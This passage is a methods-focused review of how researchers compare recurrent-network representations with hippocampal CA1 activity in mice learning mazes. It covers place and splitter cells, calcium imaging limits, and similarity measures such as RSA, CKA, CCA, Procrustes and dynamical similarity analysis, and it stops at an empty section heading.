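# Comparing neural-network representations with hippocampal CA1 activity as mice learn mazes

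## What is recorded in the hippocampus and what is read from a network

The hippocampus is a curved structure beneath the cortex of the mammalian brain that animals depend on for memory and navigation. Doctors learned about its role in memory from a patient, H.M., who could no longer form new memories after an operation in the 1950s removed the hippocampus on both sides and some surrounding tissue. Physiologists studied its role in navigation by recording from electrodes in the brains of rats. More recently, some neuroscientists have begun to train artificial neural networks on the mazes their animals run, or on strings of symbols that represent those mazes, and to compare activity inside the networks with activity in the animals' brains.

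If a mouse and a neural network learn the same maze and their internal activity comes to be organised alike, the network may have found the mouse's own solution. Its equations, which are much easier to inspect than a brain, would then explain something about how the mouse's brain works. Alternatively, the maze may permit only a few workable organisations, so that any competent learner ends up with one of them. A resemblance at the end of training can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison so far. It followed thousands of hippocampal cells in mice, and then several kinds of model, through the learning of one task with two similar-looking corridors.

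### CA1 and the cognitive map

The cells in that study lie in CA1, an output area of the hippocampus. *A dynamical computational model of theta generation in hippocampal circuits* describes the loop that carries signals there. Most outside input arrives from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and passes through the dentate gyrus and an area called CA3 to CA1, which projects back to the entorhinal cortex. A shorter path runs from the entorhinal cortex straight to CA1. According to the 2026 review *The circuitry regulation of associative learning*, the CA3 route carries associations and spatial context processed at earlier stages, while the direct route carries fresh sensory information. The CA3 fibres far outnumber those of the direct route, and they supply 92% of all the synapses in the model presented in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*.

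CA3 cells project extensively to one another, whereas CA1 cells have only very weak connections among themselves, as noted for CA1 in the anatomical review *Hippocampal architecture viewed through the eyes of methodological development*. The artificial networks in these studies are mostly recurrent, meaning that their units feed back on each other, so their wiring resembles CA3 more than CA1, where the activity is recorded. Sun and colleagues treat their recurrent networks as abstractions of CA3 and think it plausible that CA1 inherits its organisation from upstream. CA3 need not be the only source. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, a 2022 study of mice on a treadmill, attributes changes in CA1 during learning to entorhinal input.

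In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued from the behaviour of rats in mazes that the animals learn the layout of a place and can use it to find a new route. He called what they learn a cognitive map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one particular spot. Researchers now call these place cells, and the spot where one fires its place field. Together, the place fields of many cells cover a whole track. Bingman (2025) recalls in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* that researchers then spent about twenty years trying to explain nearly all the variation in a place cell's firing by position, although O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had reported other influences.

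Place cell firing can also depend on the animal's route. In a figure-of-eight maze, the animal runs up the same central stem on every lap, coming from the left on one lap and from the right on the next. In 2000, two groups working with rats found cells that fire on the shared stretch of such a maze on one kind of trial and stay quiet on the other, now called splitter cells. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include cells that fire on both kinds of trial but at different rates or in different spots. It reports that splitters make up between 10% and 60% of the place cells active on the shared stretch, with large differences between studies. Most of that evidence comes from rats, though imaging has since shown splitters in mice. A cell can be a splitter in one task and an ordinary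 place cell in another, so the name describes a cell's activity in a given maze and indicates little about its anatomy. Splitters add information to the hippocampal map that the animal cannot see, hear or feel at that moment.

### Filming the cells

Electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, with nearly exact timing. Calcium imaging is better for following large numbers of the same cells from day to day, which a study of learning requires. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers breed or infect mice so that their neurons make a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and they film the glow through a microscope.

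CA1 cells in a mouse lie more than a millimetre below the brain's surface, too deep for an ordinary two-photon microscope, which excites the fluorescent protein with pulses of near-infrared light. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* (Mizuta and Sato, 2024) describes the usual solution, in which a surgeon sucks out the piece of cortex above the hippocampus and implants a short tube as a window. Their mice need three to four weeks to recover. The experimenter then clamps the mouse's head under the lens for each session. Sun and colleagues used this method to track about 4,000 cells in each mouse over several weeks.

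Researchers can instead mount the microscope on the mouse. An early miniature microscope, or miniscope, from 2011 weighed 1.9 grams and imaged more than 200 neurons in moving mice. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* reports that a recent model captures over 1,000. Most of these devices use ordinary one-photon light. Gerasimov, Fedorov and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting neuronal circuit function and dysfunction in Alzheimer's disease mouse models* that this produces coarser images and more glare from out-of-focus tissue. Two-photon miniscopes avoid much of this. An early one, from 2001, weighed 25 grams, about as much as a young adult mouse, but later ones weigh a little over two grams, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*. *Place cells in CA1 lack topographical organization of firing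 locations* (2026) used a two-photon miniscope on mice foraging freely in a box 80 centimetres square.

A head-fixed mouse runs on a ball or wheel while screens around it show a moving corridor. This helps comparison with a network because the experimenter chooses the visual scenes, knows their order, and can turn that record into training data. But a mouse with a fixed head gets no vestibular signal, the inner ear's sense of motion, to match what it sees. Chen, King and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice*, used electrodes to record the same CA1 cells in a real square arena and a virtual one. In the virtual arena, place fields were 1.44 times larger, and firing carried less information about position and depended more on the mouse's heading. Their apparatus let the head turn, which most two-photon set-ups do not.

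*An Intranet of Things approach for adaptable control*, from Attila Losonczy's laboratory at Columbia University, provides a more direct test for imaging. The same six head-fixed mice ran on a wheel in front of screens and on a fabric belt with objects they could touch. On the belt, 44.9% of the CA1 cells qualified as place cells, against 34.9% in virtual reality, where the cells also fired less reliably from lap to lap. The place fields covered the whole track in both settings. A decoder that estimated the mouse's position from the population was off by about 28 centimetres on the virtual track, which was three metres long for all but one mouse, and by about 18 centimetres on the two-metre belt, roughly a tenth of the track in each case. CA1 therefore still maps a virtual corridor, though with more noise. The corridor has no tactile landmarks, and neither does the input to a network that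 receives only visual symbols.

### What the glow leaves out

Calcium rises and falls more slowly than a spike, and a scanning microscope takes at most tens of images a second (Sun and colleagues took ten). Some of the most discussed hippocampal activity is faster than this. In replay, cells that fired one after another along a track fire again in sequence within a fraction of a second, often while the animal rests. Mizuta and Sato consider such events hard to record precisely with calcium imaging. Voltage-sensitive proteins make it possible to track them, but so far only in small numbers of cells.

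Calcium imaging also distorts slower signals. In *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) recorded from matched populations in the motor cortex of mice that had to remember which way to lick, using electrodes in some experiments and imaging in others. With electrodes, they found that 31% of neurons changed their preference for one kind of trial partway through. With imaging using the slower GCaMP variant, they found 4 to 5%. Algorithms that estimate spikes from fluorescence recovered about half of the missing cells at best, and one of them widened the gap.

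Those percentages can't be assumed to hold in CA1, where cells fire differently. But a slow indicator still blurs each moment into the next, which can make activity in neighbouring stretches of a run look more alike than the spikes were. Newer indicators help. The jGCaMP8 proteins in *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations* gave large responses even to single spikes in the mouse visual cortex. Electrodes are also biased, because they tend to pick up the more active cells. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, concluded from the visual cortex that neither method gives a complete and unbiased picture. Imaging is adequate for measuring average activity at each position along a track, but it is a poor basis for claims about the order of events within a tenth of a second.

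### Inside a recurrent network

A recurrent network meets the maze as a sequence of observations, one per time step. Write x(t) for the observation at step t, perhaps a code for "grey wall", and h(t) for the activity of the network's internal units, its hidden activity. Each step then computes

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + V·h(t−1))

where W and V are tables of connection weights and f is a simple non-linear function. The term V·h(t−1) is the recurrence: what the units did a moment ago shapes what they do now, which gives the network a memory. A further set of weights U, the readout, turns h(t) into a probability for each possible next observation.

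The network is usually trained to predict the next observation. If it gave probability p to what came next, its penalty is −log p, and training adjusts W, V and U to make the total penalty small. The training algorithm, backpropagation through time, traces each error back through the earlier steps that contributed to it. The network is not given its location or corridor. Prediction is an attractive training goal here because several theories of the hippocampus also treat the cognitive map as a model for predicting what the animal will meet next.

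In a neural network, a researcher can read the exact activity of every hidden unit at every step and knows the readout weights. In a mouse, the microscope records a blurred signal from only some of the cells in one brain area, and nobody knows how downstream neurons weight those cells.

### A point in a space of neurons

Individual hidden units have no counterparts among CA1 cells, so the comparison has to be between whole populations. Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, are recorded at one spot in a corridor that appears on two kinds of trial. On the first day, their activity at that spot is 3, 3 and 2 on both kinds. This list is a population vector, which can be plotted as a point in a state space with one axis per neuron. Both kinds of trial give the same point, (3, 3, 2). After a week, A fires only on the first kind of trial and B only on the second, while C, an ordinary place cell, has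 not changed. The points are now (6, 0, 2) and (0, 6, 2), about 8.5 units apart, although the mouse is in the same place and sees the same walls.

If the activity of three neurons is plotted as a point in three dimensions, the point traces a curve as the mouse runs. The point could be anywhere in that space, but lap after lap it stays near the curve, and distance along the track is enough to determine where on the curve it is. A low-dimensional shape that activity stays on or near is called a neural manifold. The same idea applies to thousands of cells, though the shape cannot be drawn. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, would reserve the term for shapes that recur across sessions or animals, have curvature or topology that flat projections miss, and demonstrably constrain the activity.

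They also distinguish two origins for such a shape, which complicates the comparison with networks. A circuit's wiring may limit the patterns of activity it can produce, or the activity may take on the shape of whatever it encodes, as when the activity of cells that encode direction forms a ring because directions do. A track that returns the mouse to its start is likely to produce a loop in any system that encodes position, so loops in the mouse and the network may reflect only the track they share.

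### Corridors that look alike

Mazes with identical-looking parts make a better test because the observations alone do not determine the answer. In the two-track task of Sun and colleagues, an early cue indicates which of two later reward zones will give water, and everything else looks the same on both kinds of trial. A network receives the run as a string of symbols, in which the cue is followed by three greys and then the symbol for the first reward zone. The next symbol is water on half of the trials and the reward zone again on the other half.

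At that step, neither the current observation nor the three before it help. A learner that has lost the cue can only guess at even odds, which incurs an average penalty of log 2, about 0.69, each time. To do better, it must retain some information about which trial it is on. This is a latent state, meaning that it is true of the situation but absent from the present input. Position is also partly latent, since several grey stretches of the corridor look the same. Janelia's *Mapmaking in the mind* (2025), the institute's account of its own study, compares the problem to stepping out of a hotel lift on a floor that looks like every other. *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* (2026) reduces the problem to a maze of five places, in which the model splits one place into two internal states according to where the agent came from.

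Any learner that predicts perfectly in this task must therefore differ internally between the two kinds of trial. The task does not determine how large the difference is or what form it takes. Either a fading trace of the cue or a switch between discrete states would be enough. Duvelle and colleagues weigh both accounts of splitter cells and find that neither explains all the data. The signal is graded in time, as a fading trace would be, but it changes flexibly with the task, which fits inferred states better.

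### Two kinds of shared dynamics

When researchers say that a brain and a network share dynamics, they may mean within-trial dynamics or the learning trajectory. Within-trial dynamics are the movement of the point through the state space during one run, along the curve, past the cue and onto one of the two branches. The learning trajectory is the change in the curve itself over days or training steps, as when (3, 3, 2) split into two points over a week.

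A mouse speeds up and slows down while the network takes one step per symbol, so researchers usually align runs by position and lose the timing. Learning in the two has no shared time scale, because a session of a hundred-odd trials does not correspond to any fixed number of weight updates. Researchers can still compare the order in which parts of the two corridors become distinct in the mouse's neural activity and in the network's. Two learners can end up with the same forked curve of activity, and move along it in the same way, even if the corridors' parts became distinct in a different order. Sun and colleagues found that several models ended up separating the corridors as the mice did, but only one consistently did so in the same order.

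## Methods for measuring how alike two populations are

Testing whether a model separates two corridors as mice do requires comparing several thousand cells with perhaps a few hundred units. Individual cells and units cannot be correlated directly, because no cell has a counterpart in the network or even in another mouse.

Researchers can compare the two populations by matching conditions instead of cells. A condition might be one stretch of corridor on one kind of trial. The researcher records the mouse's population vector for each of n conditions as a row of a table X, with one column per cell. The network's hidden activity in the same conditions fills a second table, Y, with one column per unit. Each row refers to the same condition in both tables, but the columns have no such correspondence.

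Similarity measures differ mainly in which changes to the columns they ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list the main changes in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The mildest is reordering the neurons. Rotating or reflecting the state space mixes neurons but preserves every distance between conditions. Uniform scaling multiplies all activity by one number, and translation adds the same vector to every condition. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, provided it flattens none completely. A measure can't detect a change that leaves its score the same, so the choice of measure partly determines what "alike" means.

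### Distances between conditions

A population-vector correlation matrix compares a population with itself. Let a_k be the activity of neuron k at position i on one kind of trial, and b_k its activity at position j on the other kind. The entry for (i, j) is the Pearson correlation across neurons:

r(i, j) = Σ(a_k − ā)(b_k − b̄) / √[Σ(a_k − ā)² · Σ(b_k − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are averages over all the neurons. Entries on the diagonal, where i = j, compare the same spot on the two kinds of trial, and they fall as the two representations decorrelate. The order of the neurons makes no difference to r, and neither does multiplying one of the vectors by a positive number.

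Cosine similarity, which Bayones and colleagues also use for comparing population states, leaves out the subtraction of averages: cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|). Rotating the state space does not change the cosine, but it can change the Pearson correlation. The three-neuron example of the previous section ended at the points (6, 0, 2) and (0, 6, 2), whose cosine is 0.10 and whose Pearson correlation is −0.93. If the microscope also picked up 97 silent neurons, the cosine would stay at 0.10 and the correlation would rise to 0.09. The two measures therefore nearly agree in a large population where most cells are quiet at any given place, but analyzing only active cells can change the correlation substantially. Because of noise, two sets of laps through the same corridor never correlate perfectly, so a drop between corridors means little until the researcher has compared it with the correlation between,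 say, odd and even laps in one corridor.

Correlation matrices of this kind stay within one population. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares the matrices of two populations. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, set out the standard recipe. For each system, compute the distance between every pair of conditions,

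D_X(i, j) = d(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is row i of X. Do the same for Y. Then list the n(n−1)/2 distances above the diagonal in each matrix and correlate the two lists, usually by rank (Spearman's ρ). The analyst has to pick the distance d. With ordinary Euclidean distance, RSA gives the same answer after any rotation, reflection, translation or uniform scaling. With correlation distance, one minus the Pearson correlation, a rotation can change the answer.

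Suppose two neurons respond to three conditions with activity (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distances between these points are 1, 1 and 1.41. Rotating all three points by any angle preserves the distances, so RSA gives the rotated copy a similarity of 1, although each neuron's activity has changed. Multiplying the first neuron's activity by ten instead moves the points to (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The distances become 10, 1 and 10.05, and their Pearson correlation with the original distances falls to about 0.50, while the rank correlation falls only to 0.87. The stretched population still carries the same information, because a linear readout can divide the first neuron's weight by ten and produce the same output as before.

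Whether that stretch should count as a difference depends on the noise. If every neuron's activity jitters by about 1 unit, the two conditions that differ along the stretched axis are easy to tell apart on a single lap, while the two that differ only along the second axis are hard to tell apart. This matters for an animal that acts on single laps, so RSA's sensitivity to stretching isn't simply a defect.

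In mazes with repeated parts, the choice of conditions can hide differences in memory for the cue. Dividing each of the two trial types into 40 positions gives 80 conditions and 3,160 pairs. Only 40 of those pairs, about 1.3%, compare the same position across trial types. If place fields are narrow, most other pairs have dissimilar activity whether or not the cue is remembered. A network that retains no information about the cue could therefore get a fairly high RSA score against a mouse that remembers it, because both encode position.

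### Alignment and shared directions

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from the same idea as RSA but uses dot products between conditions in place of distances. After subtracting each column's average, it computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks. They showed that the numerator, which looks like a comparison of neurons with units, equals a comparison of the two tables of dot products between conditions. CKA is unaffected by rotation, translation and uniform scaling, but not by stretching.

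CKA can be misleadingly high when there are few conditions and many neurons. If X and Y contain only independent noise from thousands of neurons, the conditions in each table are nearly equidistant, so the two tables of dot products look almost identical and CKA approaches 1. Recordings of thousands of cells on a short track are prone to this kind of inflation, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses.

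Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a pattern that the two populations share, however differently each one expresses it. It chooses weights w for the mouse's cells and v for the network's units so that the weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across conditions:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then looks for the next most correlated pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. The usual score is the average of the correlations ρ. Applying an invertible linear map to either population doesn't change the score. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is desirable, since the next layer of a network can undo any such map.

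Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures with this invariance cannot distinguish between two populations if each has at least as many neurons as there are conditions and its activity spans them all. With 4,000 recorded cells and a few hundred positions, CCA would give a perfect match between the mouse and any network. Analysts usually get round this by first reducing each population to its few strongest directions, a variant called SVCCA, but the result then depends on how many directions they keep. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on networks with identical architecture and different random starting weights. CKA reliably identified corresponding layers, but the CCA-based measures did not.

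Orthogonal Procrustes takes the more literal approach of rotating one set of points onto the other and measuring what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections. If the populations differ in size, the analyst can pad the smaller with silent neurons. Unlike RSA and CKA, this is a true distance, in the sense that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B, and so researchers can safely use it to group many animals or models. Shifts and uniform scaling do change it, unless the analyst centres both sets of points and gives them equal overall size beforehand. A stricter relative, soft matching, permits only a pairing of neurons with units, with some sharing when the numbers differ. Rotations do change its score.

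The three-point example shows how much these measures can differ on the same data. Each row compares the original points with the copy stretched tenfold along the first axis.

| Measure | Score | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation | 0.50 | reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | 0.87 | as above |
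| Linear CKA | 0.80 | as above |
| CCA | 1 | as above, and any invertible linear map |
| Procrustes angle, after centring and equalising size | 0.58 radians (0 is a perfect match) | reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling |

The CCA score of 1 here doesn't show that the two populations are alike. A linear map and a shift can carry any three points that don't lie on a line onto any other three such points, so CCA would have given 1 for any such arrangement in the second population.

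### Dimension and holes

The measures so far require matching conditions for the two populations. Two other measures describe the shape of each population's activity separately, so the researcher can compare the descriptions without matching conditions.

Intrinsic dimension can be estimated by counting neighbours. Pick a point on the manifold, draw a sphere of radius r around it and count the other recorded states inside. If the states lie along a curve, doubling r doubles the count. On a surface the count goes up fourfold. In general

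N(r) = c · r^k

and k, the slope of log N against log r, estimates the dimension. Klabunde and colleagues list intrinsic dimension as unaffected by every transformation above, stretching included. In practice the estimate depends on the range of radii. Within a very small sphere, noise scatters the points in every direction and k comes out too high, while a large enough sphere takes in the whole data set and the count stops growing. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, fitted the slope where the sphere held between about 10 and 5,000 neighbours. They warn that the time scale of the activity and the number of recorded cells both have a strong influence on the result.

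Researchers often use "dimensionality" for the participation ratio as well as for intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes of the activity, and it measures how many directions the activity spreads into. A ring lying flat in a plane has a participation ratio of about 2. If the ring bends through ten dimensions, the ratio can approach 10, though the ring's intrinsic dimension is still 1. The meaning of a difference in dimensionality between a mouse and a network therefore depends on which of the two the researchers computed.

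Persistent homology detects holes in a set of points. It links every pair of points closer than r, and fills in every triangle whose three sides are linked, as r grows from zero. For twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours link up and close a loop when r reaches 0.52. The loop lasts until r is about 1.73, when large triangles cover the middle, so its lifespan is 1.21. Random scatter also makes small loops, but they fill in soon after they form, so a single long-lived loop indicates a ring. The same procedure counts separate pieces and enclosed cavities.

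Rotation and translation do not change lifespans, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. A ring also remains detectable after a good deal of bending. But if it is squashed hard enough, its two long sides come closer together than neighbouring points are, so links form across the middle before the loop can close. With few laps or noisy cells, a real ring can be missed in the same way.

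Dimension and number of holes are both coarse descriptions. A straight corridor and a circular one both have dimension 1, though the number of holes distinguishes them. Two rings with one hole each may still have their reward zones arranged quite differently. In a maze, two populations can easily match on both measures because the track itself imposes them.

### The same ring with different motion

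None of these measures depends on the order in which activity visits the points. Suppose two systems both have the same twelve points on a circle as their states. In one, activity moves 30 degrees to the next point at every time step and keeps circling. In the other, each point is stable, so activity stays wherever an input last put it. Researchers often model the circuits that hold an animal's heading in mind this way. Because the two systems have the same states, RSA, CKA, Procrustes and persistent homology all give a perfect match, even though activity changes over time differently in each.

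The difference lies in the rule that carries one state to the next. For the circulating system the rule is a matrix A₁ that rotates the plane by 30 degrees, and for the stable ring it is the identity matrix A₂, which changes nothing. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed in 2023, compares such rules. It has three steps:

1. Stack the activity at each moment with the activity at a number of earlier moments, evenly spaced in time. The longer list makes a non-linear system behave more nearly like a linear one, and partly makes up for neurons that the experiment did not record.
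2. Keep the strongest r directions and fit the matrix A that best predicts each state from the one before, x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t).
3. Compare the matrices from the two systems after aligning them: d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖, where C ranges over rotations and reflections.

For the two rings, no choice of C reduces the distance, because changing the basis of the identity matrix leaves it unchanged. The angular version of the score gives a distance of exactly 30 degrees, which is how far one system rotates while the other stays still. Because C can be a reflection, the score cannot distinguish a ring that circulates clockwise from one that circulates anticlockwise.

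Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems whose workings they knew. They trained 240 recurrent networks of various designs to remember the last pulse on each of three input channels, a task that all of them solve with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, while DSA distances between them were nearly zero. In a second test, they used three kinds of noisy network with different arrangements of stable states, and chose the inputs so that the networks' average trajectories were indistinguishable. Procrustes could not separate the three kinds, but a simple classifier using DSA distances sorted them almost perfectly. In further simulations, DSA distances changed little when the researchers bent a ring of stable points out of its plane, but rose sharply when they closed a line of stable points into a ring.

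They also used DSA to study learning, treating each training step as a time step and comparing how summary statistics of networks changed under four learning rules. A classifier using the DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for an earlier classifier on the same kind of data. The same analysis is much harder in mice, because their learning trajectories have far fewer points, at most one per session.

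*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that DSA is wrong to align systems by rotation. Two systems follow the same rule if their states can be relabelled so that taking a step in the first system and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step in the second. Few relabellings amount to a rotation of the fitted matrices, so DSA can report a large distance between systems that are relabelled copies of each other. It can also report a small distance between systems that no relabelling connects, because some rotations correspond to no relabelling. The paper demonstrates the first failure with ten versions of a simple one-variable equation and smoothly relabelled copies of each. Its alternative method, which searches over relabellings, recovered the right pattern of distances in this test, but the family of relabellings it searched contained the true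 one. No such family is known for mouse data.

The other criticism of DSA matters more for mazes. DSA fits a rule by which activity drives itself, but a mouse in a corridor and a network fed with symbols both receive a stream of input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) show in *InputDSA* that inputs can make two systems with the same internal rule look different. They instead fit x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t) + B·u(t), where u is the input, and compare A and B separately. They simulated 20-variable systems with only two variables visible, and scored how cleanly each method grouped systems with the same internal rule. Ordinary DSA scored 0.60 and InputDSA 0.94, where 1 is perfect. In recordings from rats doing a decision task, InputDSA detected a shift from activity driven by the evidence to activity driven by the circuit itself. The true input to CA1 is unknown, but they found that a substitute, such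 as the scene on the screen, can work if it resembles the real input closely enough.

DSA also needs samples evenly spaced in time, which runs aligned by position don't provide. Unless experimenters show the network scenes at the pace the mouse ran, a DSA score comparing the network with CA1 partly reflects running speed.

### Pictures of the activity

Papers on neural manifolds usually show the activity as a curve in two or three dimensions. Each method for drawing such a picture preserves only some of the relationships between states.

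Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the covariance matrix C, which measures how the neurons vary together, and factors it as C = QΛQᵀ. The columns of Q are perpendicular axes, and Λ holds the variance along each. A plot then shows the activity along the two or three axes with the most variance. Because PCA is a linear projection, it doesn't add structure that is absent from the data, but it can place distant parts of a curved shape on top of one another. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues point out that PCA keeps every kind of variance, including noise, and that highly active neurons can dominate the axes.

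Isomap is designed to preserve distances along the manifold. It links each state to its nearest neighbours, measures the shortest path through the links between every pair of states, and places the states so that straight-line distances in the picture match those path lengths. This flattens a curled-up sheet, but a single false link between two of its folds creates a shortcut that can distort the whole picture.

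MIND (manifold inference from neural dynamics) builds a manifold from network states and the transitions between them over time. Two states lie close together if activity readily moves from each to the same later states. Activity patterns that look alike but lead to different states can therefore end up apart.

UMAP also starts from each state's nearest neighbours, then arranges points in the plane so that the links between neighbours resemble those in the data. It mostly preserves which states are neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart groups of points and the size of a group mean little.

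CEBRA trains a neural network to place moments near each other if they share a label, such as the animal's position, and to push other moments apart. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, class it with methods for judging a representation by how well it aligns with behaviour. The resulting embeddings are consistent across sessions and animals, which makes them useful for comparison. But if the network was trained on position labels, a loop ordered by position is partly a result of that training. Researchers can check for this by testing the embedding on laps left out of training, or by comparing it with one trained on shuffled labels.

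Sun and colleagues used UMAP to plot activity from their mice and models, but distances in such plots can be misleading. Suppose learning has made four states fully orthogonal, with equal activity in each. All six distances between them are then equal, which no two-dimensional plot can show. If the states are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so some pairs look more alike than others even though all are equally different. The distortion gets worse with dozens of orthogonal states. UMAP's result also varies with the number of neighbours the analyst chooses and with the random start. Bayones and colleagues conclude that embeddings of this kind need validation, and Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues note that biologists have raised the same complaint about UMAP plots of genetic data, though neural activity tends to have fewer dimensions and so should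 suffer less. A claim that the representations of two corridors moved apart needs a distance or correlation computed in the full state space, with the plot as illustration.

For simple behaviour, the choice of method seems to matter little. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues applied seven dimensionality-reduction methods, including PCA, Isomap and UMAP, to recordings of 225 CA1 cells, 92 of them place cells, from a head-fixed mouse on a circular track. Every method produced a closed loop that followed the mouse's position around the track. A decoder could estimate position almost as well from one dimension of each embedding as from more, and the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 2 in each case. A ring has dimension 1, so the extra dimension may come from noise or from a variable other than position, such as speed.

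This was one session, with behaviour that a single number can describe. When they analysed richer behaviour, the non-linear methods tended to find fewer dimensions than the linear ones. They didn't run MIND or CEBRA on these data. The agreement therefore supports the finding of a loop on a simple track, but it is less reassuring for a maze in which position, trial type and expected reward all vary.

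### Rankings that depend on the measure

An analyst comparing several models of mouse CA1 activity mostly wants to know which comes closest, and different measures might rank the models the same way even when their scores differ. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this with speech, comparing 27 representations of recordings, including trained and untrained networks, with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. RSA, CKA and Procrustes gave nearly the same ranking of all 27, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. Among the 16 systems left after removing the controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64.

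In the speech comparison, the choice of conditions distorted the results more than the choice of measure. The gap of interest, between trained speech models and simple sound features, was about 0.05, but two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would have reported gaps that differed by 0.15 on average. Merging 28 vowel categories into 12 raised every score, and raised the worst representations most. Analysts of maze data have the same freedom, because no rule sets how finely to divide a corridor or whether to include the reward zones. Coarse bins might inflate the score of a poor model of CA1, as coarse vowel categories did for poor models of speech.

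Other studies test how well each measure sorts systems whose relationships are already known. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures allowing less freedom in alignment were better at telling families of networks apart. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise ranked RSA, linear CKA and soft matching highest, both for families of models and for regions of human cortex. These results seem to favour strict measures, but work on animals has complicated that conclusion.

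### How well one mouse matches another

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without reference points, so Khaous and Wisniewski provided several. An untrained network scored 0.50, trained speech models 0.90, and the reference compared with itself almost exactly 1. Simple, untrained sound features scored 0.85, so most of the trained models' score could be reached without training. A comparison with CA1 also needs an untrained baseline, because an untrained network shown scenes from a track already responds differently at different places.

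A model shouldn't have to match a particular mouse better than other mice do, so the ceiling for its score is the score that one mouse gets when compared with another by the same method. Splitting one mouse's laps in half shows only how reliable the recording is. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They look for the strictest class of mappings that still predicts one animal's neurons from another's as accurately as possible, and then allow a model only mappings from that class. If two mice need a linear map between them, for example, a model may use a linear map but nothing more flexible. They also test the mapping both from model to brain and from brain to model, since it ought to be possible to predict either of two mice's neurons from the other's.

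They tested it on electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that passively watched 118 visual stimuli. Soft matching was the worst at predicting a new mouse's activity from the others, and therefore also did poorly at identifying which area a recording came from. Linear regression did better. The best method accounted for how neurons convert input into firing by roughly undoing that conversion, fitting a linear map and then reapplying the conversion. A measure can evidently be so strict that even two mice score as dissimilar, in which case researchers can learn nothing from a model's failure to resemble a mouse.

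The direction of prediction also mattered. When the team predicted brain activity from four candidate models, strict mappings separated the models more clearly than flexible ones. The opposite held when they predicted the models from brain activity, and with the two directions averaged, the methods separated the models about equally well. On human brain scans, predicting the brain from a set of models with linear regression barely distinguished them, while predicting the models from the brain gave clearly higher scores to networks whose units lay in a sheet resembling cortex. A model can contain everything the brain does plus much that the brain lacks, and only predicting the model from the brain reveals this surplus. A recording that misses most of the brain's neurons could make the surplus look larger than it is, a problem the team leaves for later work.

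These mice were looking at pictures, so the recordings did not test maps of a maze. CA1 activity is probably harder to match between mice, because a cell that fires by the reward in one mouse has no particular counterpart in another, and the animals also differ in how they run and where they pause. For learning, the baseline also has to cover the order in which changes occur. If a model separates the reward zones before the grey stretches and the average mouse does the opposite, a researcher needs to know how often individual mice depart from that average. If two mice differ in their order as much as the model differs from either, the order is not a reason to reject the model.

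## Recordings of CA1 manifolds in mazes

Researchers usually identify place cells by tracking an animal and working out where each cell fires, which can only reveal the influence of variables they thought to measure. In the late 2010s, two groups instead looked for structure in the activity of the whole population first, then compared it with what the animal had been doing.

### Structure without behavioural labels

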